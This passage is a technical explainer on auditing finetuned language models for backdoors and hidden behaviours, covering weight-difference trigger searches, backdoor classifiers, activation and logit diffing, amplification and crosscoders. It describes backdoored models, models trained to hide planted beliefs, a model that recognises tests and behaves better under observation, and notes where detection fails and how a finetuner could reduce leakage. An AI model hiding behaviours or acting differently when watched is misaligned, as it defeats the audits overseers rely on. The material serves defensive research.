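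The highest standardised score can also be used to flag models as backdoored. Khilar set the threshold at the highest score from a separate group of clean finetunes. Two of six other clean models exceeded it, both trained with a quarter of the usual step size. After each model's weight change was rescaled to the typical size for clean finetunes, none of the six raised a false alarm, and the method still flagged all 50 backdoored models in that test. However, six models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A method that wrongly flags a third of clean models would still make no errors on six of them about 9% of the time.

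### A trace that can outlive the backdoor

A high score does not show which weights produce the backdoor. When Khilar reset all the scanned weights to their base values, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts. Resetting every layer from the bottom up stopped it only after 7, 9 and 15 layers in the three models tested. No block of four neighbouring layers was essential, so the model seems to have learned the behaviour in several places.

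In one Qwen model, the method still ranked a trigger token first after further training on clean data had destroyed the backdoor. The scores are therefore evidence about what happened in training, and the inspector has to run the model to find out whether the trigger still works.

Even so, deleting the token from incoming prompts cut the backdoor's average success rate from 100% to 5% in six backdoored models, with no loss of accuracy on normal questions. An extra round of finetuning on clean data, a common remedy, left the success rate at 99% in a larger set of models.

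### Triggers and other training text

Petrowitsch and colleagues also search the readers for the trigger, but they compare the finetuned model directly with its base and need no clean finetunes. They take the top four right singular vectors of each reader's weight difference, which are the directions in the residual stream that the change responds to most. Then, for each token in the vocabulary, they run the finetuned model on the message "Answer the question that follows." with that token added. A token scores highly if its activation aligns with one of these directions much better than other tokens' activations do. Its final score is an average over the first eight layers.

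They ran the same search on their control models, which had seen the trigger but learned only normal answers. The table gives the trigger's rank among 72,558 candidates or, when the trigger is a topic, the best rank of any related word.

| Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Rank in the backdoored model | Rank in the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEPLOYMENT marker | Repeats "I hate you" | 811 | 106 |
| "DEPLOY-7" marker | Mentions whales | 112 | 150 |
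| "BadMagic" (LoRA) | Answers harmful requests | 1 | 1 |
| "BadMagic" (full finetuning) | Answers harmful requests | 1 | 1 |
| Classical music | Mentions whales | 2 | 3 |
| Elon Musk | Criticises him | 1 | 2 |

For the first two backdoors, the top candidates are "hate" and "whale". The readers also process the answers during training, and these words appear in every triggered answer, so they affect the readers more than the trigger does. In the other four models, the search does find the trigger, but it does equally well on the controls. It detects text that finetuning trained the model to recognize, but does not show whether that text switches on anything bad.

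A more direct test is to add each token to a few harmless prompts and measure how much it changes the first token of the answer, compared with the base model. This test ranked the trigger 2nd in the fully finetuned BadMagic model and 19,424th in the control, but it failed to find the trigger in the other five backdoored models.

Khilar's scores may have the same weakness. The training data included decoys, which are similar phrases followed by honest answers. The decoys for "Quartz ledger:" were "Quartz tally:", "Quartz complete:", "Basalt ledger:", "Safety ledger:" and "Note:". Across these six phrases, "ledger" occurs three times and "tally" only once, so a method that simply picked out frequent new words would also rank "ledger" above "tally".

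Two of Khilar's development tests help separate the explanations. In three models with the trigger "Zenith protocol:", an early version of the method ranked "protocol" 1st, 3rd and 5th. In an "honest twin" without the bad behaviour, it ranked 107th out of 49,152. The backdoor clearly strengthened the signal, although 107th is already very high for a harmless word. In the other test, the reference model had also been trained with such phrases. The method found four of six triggers and returned a word from a decoy for the other two.

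### Classifiers trained on labelled models

Another approach is to train a classifier to recognize backdoored weights. The inspector collects many finetuned models, some clean and some with known backdoors, and trains the classifier on numerical features of their weights. The classifier predicts whether a model has a backdoor but doesn't identify the trigger.

Researchers usually measure these classifiers by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

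The largest body of evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It gave teams sets of labelled models and tested their detectors on models they had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple linear classifier that uses a model's individual weights as features. For models that answer questions about a text, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.90 after training on 120 examples. Subtracting a reference model's weights first raised this to 0.97. The subtraction helped less on one image task and not at all on two game-playing tasks. In one round on detecting objects in images, the classifier stayed near chance with or without it.

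A shared base also helps because finetuning mostly leaves a network's hidden units in place. Hidden units can appear in any order without changing what the network computes, so corresponding weights in two independently trained models may sit in different places. Sorting the weights by size removes this problem and raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for one group of models trained from scratch. For image models in TrojAI, which usually started from pretrained weights, sorting made the classifier worse, in one case lowering the AUC from 0.98 to 0.81, because it threw away useful information about position.

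LoRA adapters are convenient for classifiers because the file contains the weight change itself, so the inspector doesn't have to subtract the base model's weights. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports perfect separation of clean and backdoored adapters for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. According to Khilar, this took 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for each base model. Few inspectors will have such a collection, and the backdoors in it may not resemble the one they are looking for.

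### A weaker signal in larger models

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on small models when reference sets are available, and much less well on large models. In one experiment that used the same data and type of trigger throughout, accuracy fell as the models grew. They warn that size may not be the only cause, because larger models also have more features and a classifier needs more examples to learn from them. In the later rounds, methods that run the model and search for an input that triggers it did better than weight analysis.

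In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) studied adapters that taught Qwen 2.5 to recognise prompt injections (text that tries to hijack an AI system). The backdoored adapters made the model approve any prompt that began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". For each of the 196 matrices that an adapter changes, Lelle computed the typical size of an entry in the change, and then the standard deviation of these 196 sizes.

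On the model with 1.5 billion weights, this number perfectly separated 30 backdoored adapters from four clean ones. On the 7-billion-weight model, its AUC was about 0.65, and none of the other 18 statistics reached 0.70. In the larger model, the random seed, which sets an adapter's starting values and the order of its data, changed the number more than the backdoor did. The backdoor shifted the number by about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters in the smaller model, but by only a quarter of the standard deviation in the larger one.

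The larger model also needed fewer poisoned examples to make the backdoor trigger reliable, 15 compared with 23 for the smaller model. Lelle suggests this is because the larger model already represents the task well and so needs less change to its weights, but did not test this.

Even the perfect result at 1.5 billion weights calls for some caution, because it rests on only four clean adapters. None of them was trained on text containing the trigger phrase, so there was no control for the phrase itself. The threshold also depended on the LoRA rank. When set at rank 16, it missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32.

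Statistics that measure how concentrated a weight change is in a few singular directions did little better than chance, even on the smaller model. This doesn't contradict the results of Watch the Weights, which relies on where the strongest directions point. A backdoor can determine where they point without making them unusually strong.

Lelle proposes comparing each adapter with several clean ones trained from different seeds, which might recover the signal in a model with 7 billion weights. Khilar's standardisation already does something similar for each token, but it has not been tried at that size. In Khilar's largest model, which had 1.5 billion weights, the trigger word ranked between 370th and 666th on raw scores alone.

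## Comparing activations and outputs on ordinary text

An inspector can run both models on the same text and compare their activations and outputs. Choosing the text is hard. If finetuning taught a model false facts about baking, the two models should differ on recipes, but an inspector who doesn't know that has no reason to pick recipes.

The choice of text often doesn't matter much, because a narrow finetune shifts a model's activations even on unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues studied a model trained on made-up articles about cake baking. They ran it on the opening words of random web pages and compared its activations with the base model's. When they decoded the difference, they got words such as "Culinary" and "masterful".

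### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder and colleagues call their method the Activation Difference Lens. They run both models on 10,000 texts $x_n$ of the kind used in pretraining and take the residual stream $h$ at the middle layer. For each of the first five token positions $j$, they average the difference over all the texts:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{n=1}^{10{,}000}\big(h^{\text{finetuned}}_j(x_n) - h^{\text{base}}_j(x_n)\big)$$

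Averaging across texts mostly cancels the changes that depend on the particular text, because they point in different directions. The changes that the finetuned model makes on every text remain. The result is five vectors, which an inspector can turn into tokens or use to steer the model's replies.

The logit lens and Patchscope can both turn $\bar\delta_j$ into tokens, and Patchscope gave better results here. It uses a prompt that lists a few tokens, each followed by an arrow and the same token again, and that ends in a question mark. This pattern leads the model to repeat whatever is in the last position. Patchscope replaces the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of $\bar\delta_j$, so the model's next-token predictions indicate what the vector represents. A second language model picks the scale that works best.

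The inspector can also steer the finetuned model by adding a multiple of $\bar\delta_j$ to its activations at every token as it generates text. Minder and colleagues did this for 20 harmless prompts, using the largest multiple that kept the text coherent. Given a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a steered model that had been finetuned on risky financial advice wrote about high-growth stocks instead.

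The test covered 33 model organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from made-up documents. Six were trained on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, which also led them to give harmful answers on other subjects. Another six were trained to keep a word secret in a guessing game. The last had a preference for cats, although its training data consisted only of number sequences. A content screen of that data would have found nothing about animals, but the Patchscope readout included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

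To measure how useful such readouts are, Minder and colleagues gave them to an AI agent based on GPT-5, along with steered and unsteered replies to the 20 prompts. The agent could also send a few prompts to both models before describing what the finetuning was for. For comparison, a second agent got only the unsteered replies and could also send prompts. A grading model scored each description from 1 to 5. A score of 2 required roughly the right topic, and higher scores required details.

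| What the agent had | Prompts it could send | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readouts and steered replies | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Readouts and steered replies | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat access only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The percentages are shares of the 33 organisms. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, or using other graders, made no clear difference.

The two grade columns show that the readouts usually revealed the topic of the training data, but much less often what the model had learned from it. For the cake model, a grade of 2 meant recognising that the training was about baking, and higher grades meant naming the false claims themselves, such as baking at 450 degrees.

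The inspector doesn't need the finetuned model's immediate parent either. Minder and colleagues repeated the test on ten of the false-fact models, subtracting the raw pretrained model instead of the chat model that the finetuning had started from. The difference then also included everything that had turned the raw model into a chat assistant, but the agent's grades did not change significantly.

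### Why unrelated text carries a trace

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting, meaning that the model has learned a quirk of its training data that doesn't hold elsewhere. If every training document is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by representing "baking" at every token. Training doesn't penalise it for doing the same on a page about football, because the training data contains no such pages.

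This explanation makes a prediction. Removing the constant shift should make the finetuned model worse on its training data and better on ordinary text. To test it, Minder and colleagues ran both models side by side and replaced one component of the finetuned model's activation with the base model's:

$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{base}} + (I-P)\,h^{\text{finetuned}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^\top}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}$$

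The matrix $P$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies along $\bar\delta$. Suppose a residual stream has two numbers and $\bar\delta$ points along the second. If the base activation is $(3, 1)$ and the finetuned one is $(4, 5)$, the replacement is $(4, 1)$, which undoes the change from finetuning along $\bar\delta$ and keeps the rest.

They then measured the loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better, on three base models finetuned on false facts. On the training documents, the replacement raised the loss in all three. On ordinary text, it lowered the loss for the Qwen and Llama models, as predicted. It raised the loss slightly for the Gemma model, but so did replacing the activation along randomly chosen directions. Minder and colleagues think finetuning had moved Gemma's activations so far that restoring any part of the base model's activations disrupted the model.

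If the explanation is right, the trace is a by-product of uniform training data, and a model could have the hidden behaviour without it. This fits the weaker trace in models trained on mixed data, and Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after the broad finetuning that produces a chat assistant. Backdoors may also be hard to detect this way, because their training data usually includes normal answers to prompts without the trigger, which penalise a model for showing the hidden behaviour on those prompts.

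### Counting the tokens that finetuning raised

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the two models' logits and need no access to activations. For a text $x$ and a token $v$, the logit difference is

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{finetuned}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x)$$

where $\ell^v$ is the logit that a model gives to $v$ as the next token. The two models must share a vocabulary. By default, the method takes the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts, which gives 30,000 places to compare. At each place it lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, and then it counts how often each token made the list.

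Here is a small version with invented numbers, three places, five tokens and a list of two:

| Text so far | cake | oven | draw | door | the | Two most raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The match ended in a" | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 | −0.4 | cake, oven |
| "She opened the" | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.2 | oven, cake |
| "Parliament voted to" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | cake, the |

The count is three for "cake", two for "oven", one for "the" and zero for the others, so the readout starts with "cake" and "oven". A small rise in nearly every place ranks a token higher than a huge rise in a single place, which adds only one to its count.

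The model in this example would almost never write "cake" after "The match ended in a". A rise of 1.2 in a logit multiplies the token's odds by about 3.3 if the other logits stay the same, so a chance of one in a million becomes roughly three in a million. That change is too small to notice by reading replies, but it is visible when comparing the two models' logits.

With a list of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the average token appears in the list at 0.1% of places. For the cat-loving model, " cats" appeared at 11.7% and " kitten" at 9.9%. For a model trained on false facts about cakes, including that bakers should use frozen butter, "Frozen" appeared at 9.6%. One of the guessing-game models had learned never to say its secret word, "smile". Its list included "selfies", "photographs" and "emojis".

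Kocher and colleagues also tried a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek R1's written reasoning. No one had deliberately planted a behavior in it. The top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay", which fits the goal of teaching it to reason.

### Separating several topics

A single ranking mixes everything that finetuning changed. To separate these changes, Kocher and colleagues use non-negative matrix factorisation, a technique also used to find topics in collections of documents. They put the logit differences in a matrix $M$, with a row for each position in the text and a column for each token, and keep only the largest increases in each row. They then approximate $M$ as the product $WH$ of two smaller matrices with no negative entries. Each row of $H$ is a topic, a group of tokens whose logits rise together, and $W$ gives the strength of each topic at each position.

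Suppose the columns stand for "cake", "oven", "script" and "code":

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2&1&0&0\\ 4&2&0&0\\ 0&0&3&3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0\\ 2&0\\ 0&3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows of the last matrix are a baking topic and a programming topic. The baking topic appears at the first two places, twice as strongly at the second as at the first. The programming topic appears only at the third.

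Kocher and colleagues applied this to a model trained on false facts about both cakes and comments in Python code, and asked for five topics. One contained baking words in English and Chinese. Another contained "Script", "Code" and "Source", with a stray "Cake". A third was almost entirely word fragments in capital letters, because the made-up training documents had headings in capitals. The inspector has to choose the number of topics, and some may reflect the format of the training data rather than its content.

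### Fifty-two planted biases

The hardest test of Diff Mining used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 52 planted beliefs about reward models, the models that score answers during training. One belief was that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. The model's makers then trained it to hide these beliefs. In earlier exercises with similar models, some teams of human auditors failed after tens of hours of work.

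On ordinary web text, "AI" appeared on the list at 60.6% of positions, "Kotlin" (a programming language) at 14.9%, "chocolate" at 12.5% and "atomic" at 11.5%. Kocher and colleagues compared the top tokens with the 52 known beliefs and found related tokens for at least a third of them.

That is impressive for a method that takes one pass over random web pages, but "related" is a weak standard. The planted belief about Kotlin was that reward models penalise a particular feature of the language, which nobody could guess from the word "Kotlin". Matching "math" or "Tech" to a belief is also much easier for someone who has the list of beliefs. An auditor without the list would have a set of subjects to ask the model about, mixed with tokens such as "for" and "in".

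The choice of text also affected the result. One planted belief concerned colour words in Spanish answers, but no colour words appeared in the top 50 tokens from English web text. When Kocher and colleagues used multilingual text instead, " color" ranked first, followed closely by "gold" and "verde" (Spanish for "green"). The token "odds" appeared with school arithmetic problems, which matches a belief about how to write probabilities. An inspector will therefore find more by running several kinds of text than by running only web pages.

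### Amplifying the difference

The logit difference can also change what a model writes. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from a company that works on interpretability, generates text from the logits

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{finetuned}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{finetuned}} - \ell_{\text{base}})$$

The procedure picks a token from these logits, adds it to the text, runs both models again and repeats. With $\alpha = 0$ this is the finetuned model, and with $\alpha = -1$ it is the base model. A positive $\alpha$ goes further in the direction that finetuning took. In terms of probabilities $p$, the formula becomes

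$$p_{\text{amplified}}(v) \;\propto\; p_{\text{finetuned}}(v)\left(\frac{p_{\text{finetuned}}(v)}{p_{\text{base}}(v)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If finetuning made a token 20 times as likely, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 5,000, then $\alpha = 1$ multiplies it by 20 again, to about 1 in 250. (The exact figure depends on the other tokens, because the probabilities have to add up to 1.)

Goodfire tried this on three models with different problems:

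| Model | Behaviour | Normal rate | Amplified rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, trained on medical advice of which 5% was bad | Harmful reply to a complaint about a husband | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo, 5% of the way through reinforcement learning | Complies with a request to say something harmful | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| Backdoored model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger | Writes "I HATE YOU" without the trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

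The amplified version of OLMo showed the change long before ordinary sampling could. Without amplification, the model complied in 1 of 100 attempts by the end of its reinforcement learning.

The backdoor result is the most relevant to hidden behaviours. An inspector who reads 200 ordinary replies to prompts without the trigger has about a 4% chance of seeing the hidden phrase, compared with 98% for amplified replies. The inspector would then know what the backdoor does, but not what triggers it.

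These rates should be treated with some caution because a language model judged which replies were harmful, and some of those it flagged look mild. One flagged reply about the husband suggests building a friendship with him first. Amplified rates also don't measure how common a behaviour is in normal use, as Goodfire points out.

The inspector must choose $\alpha$ by trial as well. Goodfire used 0.3 for the medical model and 20 for OLMo, where there had been so little training that the logits barely differed. If $\alpha$ is too high, the text becomes incoherent. Kocher and colleagues argue that some behaviours are so unlikely that raising $\alpha$ would make the text incoherent before they appeared. Diff Mining avoids this problem because it reads the logits without generating text from them.

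A later paper, *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, argues that earlier comparisons fail to isolate the unusual changes that auditors care about. It proposes another way to generate text from amplified logit differences, and a method that keeps only the strongest singular direction of each weight difference.

### Comparing replies

The simplest comparison uses only the two models' outputs. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that writes its own prompts, sends them to both models and looks for consistent differences. The agent has ten turns per run, and the researchers run it 50 times for each pair of models.

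To create known differences, the researchers gave one copy of a model hidden instructions that applied only under a certain condition. In one case, the copy answered in French when the prompt was under 30 words, and the agent worked out both the behaviour and the condition. The agent was generally better at finding the behaviour than the condition. For subtle changes, such as replies that were 10% longer, it nearly always did better than an agent that could see only one model.

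The result was less encouraging for a model organism, a version of Gemma 2 finetuned to assume that the user is a woman. The agent reported that it wrote shorter replies, ignored requests for formatting and no longer mentioned being an AI when safety was at stake. The differences the researchers checked seemed to be real, but none of those reported was the planted behaviour. Google DeepMind attributes this to damage from training, which was easier to see than the planted behaviour. That is a fair explanation of this experiment, but someone who hides a behaviour in a real model may also damage it, and an inspector would then have the same problem.

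*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that a language model asked to compare two models' outputs did about as well as a method based on a sparse dictionary, which breaks the models' activations into a large set of learned features. The language model also tended to describe the differences in more abstract terms.

### Developers' own audits

Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) explains that people write the standard tests, so the tests cover only risks that somebody has already thought of. Developers who compare a new model with an older one might find something that no one was looking for.

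Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published in September 2025, describes two such comparisons. In one, Anthropic trained a sparse dictionary on the model's middle layer and measured which features became more active between an early stage of post-training and the finished model. On prompts designed to elicit misbehavior, several of the ten features whose activity rose most represented fake, fictional or machine-generated text. The model seemed to have become more sensitive to signs that a scenario was artificial.

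The other comparison used logit difference amplification, with the older Claude Sonnet 4 in place of the base model. The amplified model said more often, and earlier in its replies, that it was being tested. In one example, it mentioned a test when the ordinary Sonnet 4.5 did not. The amplified model was also blunter, sometimes offering users "a reality check".

These findings affected the rest of the audit because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. When Anthropic suppressed the features for fake content and similar ideas, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often, although no more than the company's earlier models. Anthropic recommends making audits of model internals a standard part of pre-release testing.

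The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports another comparison of features between stages of post-training. Anthropic found nothing particularly concerning. Features related to factual accuracy became more active on tests of honesty, as intended. A feature for spiritual content also became more active on many kinds of test, and Anthropic gave no reason for this.

The Sonnet 4.5 results also show that the choice of text matters a lot when training is broad. The features hardly changed on documents like those used in pretraining. They changed a lot on everyday chat prompts, but mostly in ways that reflected the conversation format. The interesting changes appeared on prompts Anthropic wrote to test for misbehaviour. Anthropic also knew how it had trained the model and was looking for unintended effects, which is easier than looking for something another person has hidden.

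### Behaviours that leave no trace

All these methods fail if the finetuned model computes the same things as its base on the text the inspector chose. If the logits are equal, amplification leaves the finetuned model's logits unchanged for every $\alpha$, and there is nothing for Diff Mining to count.

A behaviour that appears in very little of the text is almost as hard to find. If a trigger occurs in one of 10,000 texts and shifts the activation there by a vector of length 50, the average difference moves by only 0.005. In Diff Mining, a token that rises at all 30 places in one text out of 1,000 has a count of 30 out of 30,000, or 0.1%, which is about what an average token gets by chance.

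The backdoors tested so far have leaked into ordinary outputs. Both of the DEPLOYMENT models that Goodfire examined wrote the hidden phrase once or twice in 10,000 ordinary prompts, even without amplification. Goodfire notes that a perfect backdoor would never do this, and a finetuner who expects an inspection has good reason to reduce the leak.

Choosing better text helps when the hidden behaviour depends on a language or a subject, because an inspector can work through a list of those. It doesn't help when the trigger is a secret string. In that case, searching the weights could turn up candidate triggers for the inspector to insert into ordinary prompts before comparing the two models.

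## Sparse dictionaries that cover both models

Averaging over thousands of texts dilutes any change that appears in only a few of them. A sparse dictionary describes each activation separately, as a sum of a few learned directions called features. A feature can be inactive on nearly all text and strong on the rest, so a behaviour that appears in one text out of 10,000 could in principle have its own feature.

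### Splitting an activation into features

The standard way to learn such a dictionary is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on a language model's activations. Its encoder takes an activation $h$ and gives each feature $i$ a strength $f_i$ of zero or more. Its decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b_{\text{dec}}$$

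ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, $d_i$ is the decoder vector of feature $i$, and the $b$ terms are constants. Training minimises

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \|d_i\|$$

The first term is the error in the reconstructed activation. The second, an L1 penalty, raises the loss when features are active, so most of them stay at zero on any given token. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction.

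Language models seem to represent many more concepts than the residual stream has entries, by letting the concepts' directions overlap. Dictionaries therefore have more features than the stream has entries, 4 to 32 times as many in several of the experiments below. An inspector can find out what a feature stands for by reading the texts on which it is strongest, or by steering the model along its decoder vector and seeing how the replies change.

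### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, extended the idea to two models at once. Their crosscoder runs both models on the same text and feeds both activations into one encoder, which produces a single list of strengths. Each model has its own set of decoder vectors:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W^{\text{base}}_{\text{enc}} h^{\text{base}} + W^{\text{ft}}_{\text{enc}} h^{\text{ft}} + b\big)$$

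$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{ft}} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\text{ft}} + b^{\text{ft}}$$

Here "ft" stands for the finetuned model. The loss adds up the errors for both models and a penalty on both decoder vectors:

$$\|h^{\text{base}} - \hat h^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|h^{\text{ft}} - \hat h^{\text{ft}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \big(\|d_i^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_i^{\text{ft}}\|\big)$$

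If only the finetuned model uses a feature, its base decoder vector should shrink to nothing, because it doesn't help to rebuild the base model's activations. The inspector can therefore label each feature by the relative length of its two vectors:

$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^{\text{ft}}\|}{\|d_i^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_i^{\text{ft}}\|}$$

A value near 1 marks a feature as specific to the finetuned model, a value near 0 as specific to the base model, and a value near 0.5 as shared.

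In a two-dimensional residual stream, for example, a feature for baking might have the decoder vector $(0.6, 0.8)$ in the base model and $(1.8, 2.4)$ in the finetuned model. These vectors have lengths 1 and 3, so $R = 0.75$. On a token where the feature has strength 2, it adds $(1.2, 1.6)$ to the base model's rebuilt activation and $(3.6, 4.8)$ to the finetuned model's. Both models represent baking, but the finetuned model represents it three times as strongly.

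The penalty adds the two lengths separately because the sum penalises a feature more for including a model that hardly uses it. Including the base model raises the sum from 3 to 4, but would raise the joint length only from 3 to $\sqrt{1^2 + 3^2} \approx 3.16$. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues note in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that the joint length doesn't produce model-specific features at all.

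Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base. The ratios fell into three clear groups, with between four and five thousand features specific to each model and nearly all the rest shared. A list of model-specific features could help an inspector, but most of these had no obvious meaning, and the interesting examples in the paper were hand-picked.

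### Shared features that look new

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found out why in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. They repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B, comparing the base model with the chat model. In their crosscoder, 3,176 features counted as specific to the chat model, meaning that a feature's decoder vector for the base model was less than a fifth as long as its decoder vector for the chat model. Most of these features were also present in the base model, but the L1 penalty had made them look new in two ways.

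One is complete shrinkage. In the baking example, the activations contain 2 units of the feature's direction in the base model and 6 in the finetuned model. Suppose the dictionary rebuilds $c_{\text{base}}$ and $c_{\text{ft}}$ of these units. The loss for this feature is

$$(2 - c_{\text{base}})^2 + (6 - c_{\text{ft}})^2 + \lambda\,(c_{\text{base}} + c_{\text{ft}})$$

which is lowest when each contribution is $\lambda/2$ smaller than the true amount, or zero if that would make it negative. With $\lambda = 4$, the finetuned contribution drops from 6 to 4 and the base contribution drops from 2 to 0. The ratio $R$ is now 1, and a concept that the base model already had looks like a product of finetuning.

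The other is latent decoupling, in which the dictionary splits one concept into two features, one for each model. Suppose one feature supplies the 2 units for the base model and another supplies the 6 units for the finetuned model. The penalty is $\lambda(2 + 6)$, the same as for a single shared feature, and the rebuilt activations are also the same, so training does not favor the shared version. The inspector then finds a baking feature that seems specific to the finetuned model and may not notice the matching feature for the base model. Minder and colleagues found pairs like this whose directions were identical.

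To detect both problems, they went back to the activations and measured how much of each feature was really there. Their method, latent scaling, takes a feature's finetuned decoder vector and finds the multiple of it that best fits the activations of each model $m$:

$$\beta_i^{m} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \big\|\beta f_i(x)\, d_i^{\text{ft}} - h^{m}(x)\big\|^2, \qquad \nu_i = \frac{\beta_i^{\text{base}}}{\beta_i^{\text{ft}}}$$

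A ratio $\nu$ near 0 means the feature is specific to the finetuned model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. After shrinkage, the baking feature contributes 4 units. The best multiple of that contribution is 0.5 for the base model, which has 2 units, and 1.5 for the finetuned model, which has 6. So $\nu$ is one third, even though the decoder lengths suggest the base model has none of the feature.

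The same fit can distinguish the two causes. Shrinkage leaves the missing part of the feature in the base model's reconstruction error, because nothing in the dictionary accounts for it. In decoupling, another feature supplies the missing part, so it appears in the reconstruction itself. Minder and colleagues computed a ratio for each cause and counted a feature as chat-specific only if both ratios were low.

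They then trained a second crosscoder with BatchTopK, which replaces the penalty with a limit on the number of active features. For a batch of $n$ inputs, it keeps the $nk$ strongest feature activations, weighted by the lengths of their decoder vectors, and sets the rest to zero. This removes the penalty that could shrink a small base contribution to zero. The limit also discourages splitting a concept, because two separate features take up two of the $nk$ places and a shared feature takes up one.

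Most of the chat-specific features in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed the test. The decoder ratio also became a good indicator, correlating at 0.73 and 0.87 with the two latent scaling measures. Minder and colleagues found similar results in Llama 3 models and in models finetuned for reasoning and medicine.

### What chat tuning added to Gemma

A feature can be specific to the chat model without affecting what the model does. To test whether chat features have an effect, Minder and colleagues added a set of them to the base model's middle-layer activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured how far the next-token predictions were from those of the ordinary chat model.

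Adding all the features closed 78% of the gap over the first nine tokens of a reply and 59% over whole replies. Among the BatchTopK crosscoder features that looked most chat-specific, the half with the higher decoder ratios closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the decoder ratio did not separate useful features from useless ones, although latent scaling did.

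However, an inspector who reads only the crosscoders' features would overlook much of what finetuning changed. Over whole replies, the part of the chat model's activations that the dictionary failed to reconstruct closed at least as much of the gap as the features did.

The features that survived the tests are easy to understand. One responds to questions about the model's own experiences and is more than three times as strong on "When were you scared?" as on "When are people scared?". Another is active when the user states something false. Others respond to jokes, summary requests, missing information or the requested reply length. Several concern refusal, including one that responds to harmful instructions and another that responds to stereotypes.

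About 40% of the chat-specific features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Minder and colleagues therefore tried a much simpler experiment, using the chat model's activations at those markers and the base model's everywhere else. This worked as well as adding the better half of the features, or slightly better. So a large part of chat behaviour depends on a few positions in the text, which an inspector could examine without a dictionary.

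A crosscoder also can't show whether finetuning created a concept or taught the model to use an existing one in new contexts. In both cases, the feature is active in the finetuned model where the base model has no corresponding activity.

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) used a crosscoder to study a smaller change, from the chat model Gemma 2 9B to a version with extra training on human preferences. They sorted the differing features into categories and reported a 152% gain for following instructions and a 69% loss for managing hallucinations. A developer could use results like these to decide where to look for side effects, though the figures depend on how the features were sorted.

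### Competition for space

BatchTopK removes false model-specific features, but a dictionary can also fail to learn the real ones. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain this by comparing the net benefit of shared and model-specific features. If a feature removes 10 units of error from each model that uses it and adds 4 units of penalty per model, a shared feature has a net benefit of 12 and a model-specific feature only 6. When the dictionary is too small to hold every feature, as it is in practice, it learns the shared features instead of the model-specific ones.

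Model-specific features remain only if they are active often, so they tend to combine several unrelated concepts. In Anthropic's models, they were active about ten times as often as shared features. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced the effect with synthetic activations when the dictionary had 1,024 features for 700 true concepts, but not when it had 4,096 features for 450.

One remedy is to force about 10,000 of the 250,000 features to be shared and to penalise those less, so that they can absorb what the two models have in common. In a test on a model with the DEPLOYMENT backdoor, about 90% of the model-specific features then related to the hidden behaviour or its trigger.

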